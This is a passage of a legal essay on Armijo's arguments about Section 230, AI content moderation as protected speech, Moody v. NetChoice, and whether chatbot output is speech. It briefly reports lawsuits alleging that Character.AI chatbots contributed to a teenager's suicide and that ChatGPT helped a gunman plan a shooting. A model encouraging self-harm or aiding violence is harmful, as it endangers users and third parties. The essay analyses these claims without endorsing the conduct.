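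Suits over addictive design have gone further. Armijo noticed the theory early, in another of Hawley's 2019 bills. The bill would have banned features such as autoplay, and he compared it to litigation over nicotine in cigarettes. In 2023 the California judge handling hundreds of such cases rejected the products liability claims but allowed claims for negligence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said their apps had harmed her mental health. Her case had to rest on the apps' features, not on what other users had posted. The 2023 ruling was consistent with Armijo's doubts about products liability, but the Los Angeles jury applied the reasonableness standard he feared more, without any change to Section 230.

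In November 2025 Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced a bill that reflects the idea he opposed. It would require large social media companies to use reasonable care in designing their recommendation algorithms, and would let people sue over physical injuries if the companies did not. The bill leaves out small platforms, so much of his argument about entrenchment does not apply to it, but his objection that nobody knows in advance what "reasonable" means still does.

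The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, sets a deadline instead. Platforms of any size must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the FTC enforces the rule. The railway forum's volunteers, who took from Friday night to Monday morning, would have missed the deadline. The act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, which gives the volunteers good reason to delete material before checking it.

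## What does he argue about AI that moderates speech, and does it extend to AI that writes?

If Congress repealed Section 230, platforms would fall back on the First Amendment. In part of his Florida article, Armijo asks whether that defense still works when software rather than a person takes a post down.

### Does a moderation algorithm express anything?

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *Machine Speech* (2013) that the First Amendment does not cover software that performs a function without communicating ideas. A navigation app that picks a route is one example. If a moderation algorithm is another, a legislature could regulate it almost as freely as car brakes.

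Armijo calls this reasoning "deeply misguided". He accepts that the First Amendment protects "human speakers and authors, not machines", and cites Wu for the point. But he draws the opposite conclusion, because people write the algorithms. Suppose Facebook publishes a rule against posts praising a terrorist group and builds software to find and delete them. In Armijo's view, each deletion is Facebook's editorial judgment, just as it would be if an employee had deleted the post.

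He adds that scholars who study algorithmic bias must assume that algorithms are speech, since bias is expressive. This argument is weak because a tool can be biased without expressing a view. A pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that measures blood oxygen, can read less accurately on dark skin, and a filter can delete too many posts in one dialect because its makers trained it on poor examples.

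His main argument is stronger, but it depends on how closely the software follows its makers' choices. Armijo describes AI as a tool that assists decisions rather than making them. That is true of a program that flags posts for a human reviewer, but less true of the system Mark Zuckerberg described to Congress, which would stop offending posts before anyone saw them. Armijo also mentions a report that Twitter's software for removing white supremacist material would have caught tweets by Republican politicians. Twitter had no rule against Republican politicians, so those deletions would not clearly have reflected anyone's judgment.

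To support his doubts about how well software understands context, Armijo cited Facebook's disclosure that its tools had caught about 38 percent of what it classed as hate speech in early 2018. That figure is now old, and it is easy to misread. It measured how much of the hate speech Facebook removed had been found by software before a user reported it, not how much the software missed or how often it was wrong.

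By the end of 2020 Facebook put the share at about 97 percent, but mistakes remained common. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been errors. Meta stopped automatic scans for less serious violations but kept them for those such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can use context that the filters of 2018 could not, such as whether a writer is quoting a slur to condemn it. Armijo's technical doubts are therefore weaker now than when he wrote.

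### Filters that work like censors

In *Speech Regulation by Algorithm* (2021), published in the William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal, Armijo pays more attention to the users whose posts are removed. According to the abstract, AI already regulates more expression than any legislature or agency does, or soon will.

He begins with the conclusion of the Florida article, that automated moderation is the platform's own protected speech, so government may not dictate its content. A user's free speech claim against a platform is no stronger because software made the decision.

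But Armijo also criticizes the practice he has just defended. He argues that software that blocks a post before publication works much like a prior restraint. The user gets no advance notice and no explanation a layperson could understand. He also argues that automated moderation inevitably removes too much. A law that restricted speech so broadly would normally be unconstitutional for that reason alone, and he expects the problem to grow as AI moderates more.

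His remedy is for platforms to give users many of the notice and procedural rights that the First Amendment requires governments to provide. The Supreme Court described such rights in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before anyone could show them. The Court said that a censor must act quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film is unprotected. A platform that borrowed from this model might tell a user at once that it had blocked her post, name the rule it had applied, and have a person review the decision within days.

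The comparison with censorship is imperfect. An exhibitor who showed a film without the board's approval broke the law, whereas someone blocked by Facebook can post on another site. Newspaper editors also reject letters before publication, usually without giving reasons, and nobody calls that a prior restraint. If Facebook is an editor, as Armijo says, he needs to explain why it owes its contributors more than a newspaper does. One possible answer is that billions of people depend on a few platforms, whose software may reject a post that no person has read. That may be a good reason for Facebook to treat users better, but American courts have not accepted a publisher's power as a reason to let government overrule its choices.

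### *Moody v. NetChoice*

Armijo's claim that government may not dictate moderation received support in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited large platforms' power to remove or demote posts, and two trade associations asked the courts to strike the laws down entirely. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as direct messages, Gmail and the online marketplace Etsy.

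Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless explained, for a majority of five on this point, why Texas probably could not apply its law to Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. She relied on a 1974 case in which the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized. She reasoned that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expression. Platforms do this with algorithms and at enormous scale, but they write those algorithms to apply their own standards. Texas could not override their choices merely because it wanted a different balance of views. Armijo had made a similar argument three years earlier.

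The majority did not decide how the First Amendment treats a feed that responds only to a user's behavior and applies no content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, addressed this in a separate opinion. She wrote that if people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and build an algorithm to do it, the First Amendment protects their choice even if no person checks each deletion. Armijo makes almost exactly the same argument. Barrett was less certain about an algorithm that just shows users what it predicts they will like. She also asked what would happen if owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", tell it to remove "hateful" posts, and let a large language model decide what is hateful.

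Armijo could reply that the owners still chose to exclude hateful posts, just as a publisher makes a choice by hiring an editor. But a human editor has First Amendment rights, and on Armijo's premise a language model has none. As a model makes more of the decisions, less of the judgment comes from anyone the Constitution protects. Better AI would make fewer of the mistakes that worried Armijo, but it could also weaken his constitutional argument.

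Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, also doubted that AI decisions are as expressive as human ones, since even the programmers may not understand them. Austin and Levy (2025) turned a similar doubt into a general rule in *Speech Certainty*, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect speech that a speaker does not know he has said. They reason that programmers cannot be sure what a machine-learning system will produce, so its output is not their speech. The rule would remove protection from much automated moderation as well as from chatbots. It seems too strict for moderation, because an editor who tells her staff to reject every letter containing a racial slur has made an editorial choice before any letter arrives.

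Lower courts are now ruling on the kind of feeds that *Moody* set aside. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block most of a California law restricting personalized feeds for minors. It said whether such a feed is expressive depends on the facts of each algorithm. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a highly critical account, summarizes the ruling as protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. If other courts adopt that distinction, Armijo's argument would still protect deletions but not the software that decides which posts to promote. The distinction is hard to reconcile with *Moody*, where the majority treated ranking and removal as parts of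 the same editorial product.

### Who could enforce a right to an explanation?

The abstract of *Speech Regulation by Algorithm* calls for procedural rights without naming anyone who would enforce them. Platforms could adopt them voluntarily. Meta has partly done so by creating the Oversight Board, an outside panel that hears users' appeals, and agreeing to follow its rulings on individual posts. A platform could also promise an appeal in its terms of service, which might let a user sue for breach of contract, but the platform writes those terms and can change them.

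A legislature could require platforms to explain their moderation decisions without telling them what to remove. The Florida law gave a platform seven days to send a user a "thorough rationale" for removing or altering a post. Texas required notice at the time of removal and a decision on any appeal within 14 days. The Eleventh Circuit thought Florida's rule was probably unconstitutional because platforms would have to explain millions of decisions a day. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas rule, reasoning that platforms only had to expand a complaints process they already ran.

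The U.S. Supreme Court left the disagreement to the lower courts, telling them to ask whether the explanations would "unduly burden" expression. Alito noted that many platforms already offered notice and appeals, and that the European Union required explanations under its Digital Services Act. The European law also lets users challenge a removal and forbids platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. EU users therefore have a legal right to much of what Armijo recommends, which U.S. users generally get only if a platform chooses to offer it.

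Armijo could support a law of this kind without contradicting himself, since he accepts compelled disclosure about political advertising. But the law could still change a platform's editorial choices indirectly, because the platform may delete less if explaining a deletion costs more than leaving the post up.

### What his premises imply about chatbots

Armijo does not appear to have said publicly whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Both of his articles on algorithms came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* opposes regulating platforms' algorithms but does not assume that the same arguments cover chatbots, and it leaves generative AI for separate study. What follows is an inference from Armijo's premises, not a position he has taken.

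His claim that all algorithms begin with human authors gives a chatbot's developer a reasonable case for protection. Developers train a model to give some answers rather than others and write rules about what it should refuse. If a company decides that its chatbot will not write racist jokes, it makes much the same choice as a platform that deletes them. A state law requiring the chatbot to write the jokes would override that choice.

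The case is weaker for what a chatbot writes. A moderation algorithm applies a rule to someone else's post, and the person who made the rule can know in advance what it is meant to do. But nobody at the chatbot's company wrote its answer, and perhaps nobody there would agree with it. The company also cannot treat the model as the speaker, because Armijo says the First Amendment does not protect machines.

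Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, relied on this difference in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that developers build chatbots to produce almost any idea or opinion, so a chatbot's answer doesn't express the developer's thoughts, just as a child's words don't express her parents' thoughts. The answer is not the user's speech either, since asking a question does not make someone the author of the reply.

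Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, disagree. In a court brief, they stressed the human choices behind a chatbot's words. According to EFF, the output can reflect the expressive choices of both creators and users. This is close to Armijo's premise, but the word "can" is important because some answers reflect those choices much more than others do.

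What people do with a chatbot's words also matters. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the possible rights of AI systems, users and developers, and distinguishes a private conversation with a chatbot from the publication of its output elsewhere. Suppose a woman has a chatbot draft a letter opposing a new stadium, corrects it, and sends it to her local newspaper. She has adopted the words, so she is clearly the human speaker in Armijo's argument. If she only asks the chatbot who is paying for the stadium, the answer is not her speech, and the developer may not have chosen any of it.

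A footnote in Armijo's Florida article suggests another basis for protection. He says there that the traditional reasons for protecting speech also support protecting "algorithmic speech", and he cites an article by Margot Kaminski on AI authors. Those reasons include democratic self-government and a marketplace of ideas, which both depend partly on what an audience can hear. A reader can learn something true about a stadium's finances from a text with no human author. But the footnote supports an argument about moderation, and one sentence is not enough to show that he would protect chatbots for their users' sake.

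### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A court first faced the question after the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had been using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in Florida in October 2024, blaming the chatbots for his death.

The company argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims. She replied that words are not speech unless a person means to communicate something by them. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, she relied on a case about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear him talk. The judges there refused to consider whether anyone had violated Blackie's free speech rights, because a cat is not a person.

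In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. Yet she found that users had a right to receive the chatbot's "speech" and that the company could assert that right for them. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed out that by saying "at this stage" she seemed to invite the company to try again later.

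Conway also drew on Barrett's doubts in *Moody*. AEI, a Washington think tank, published a commentary objecting that Barrett had been writing about a platform's editorial choices, whereas Conway's case depended on the rights of listeners. The objection is fair, and Armijo's argument could not have settled the case for the same reason. He explains why a company may have a right to choose what it publishes, but a user's right to read something does not depend on whether the company meant to say it.

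The case did not resolve the question. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, which does not bind other judges.

### Listeners, and liability for what a chatbot writes

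Defenders of protection thought Conway had made a basic mistake. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) begins by attacking her remark that the company had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected. EFF made a strong practical point for this side, warning that a government might ban chatbots that criticized it if their output had no protection at all.

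The main legal support for this view is that American courts have long protected audiences as well as speakers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's point that the First Amendment can cover the words of foreign propagandists and the dead, because those words benefit listeners. But the paper argues that a listener is not enough and that a person must also have intended to communicate, since the sound of a falling tree does not become speech when someone hears it.

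The tree is a poor comparison for a chatbot that explains a tax law, because the chatbot's user receives information in ordinary language. Still, Volokh's examples all involve people who once meant to say something. Armijo insists on human speakers, which puts him closer to the paper than to a pure theory of listeners' rights, although he could accept a chatbot's developers as those speakers.

Protection would not make the companies immune from liability. Lyons (2026) noted in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the law can still punish output that falls outside the First Amendment, such as false statements. Armijo's work suggests that a developer would be more exposed than a platform in one respect. He distinguishes a company that carries other people's words from one that speaks for itself, as a Rwandan radio station did when it called for murder during the 1994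 genocide. A developer that claims a chatbot's answer as its own expression gives up the defense that somebody else said it. TikTok faced a similar problem in *Anderson*.

The developer would still have defenses based on its state of mind. A private person suing for defamation may need to show only negligence, but incitement requires intent. A company that knew nothing of a conversation would rarely have that intent, and Armijo's premise rules out attributing intent to the chatbot. Plaintiffs therefore have reason to base their claims on how a company designed or tested its product instead of on incitement.

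A lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University raises some of these issues. The widow of a man killed there says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.
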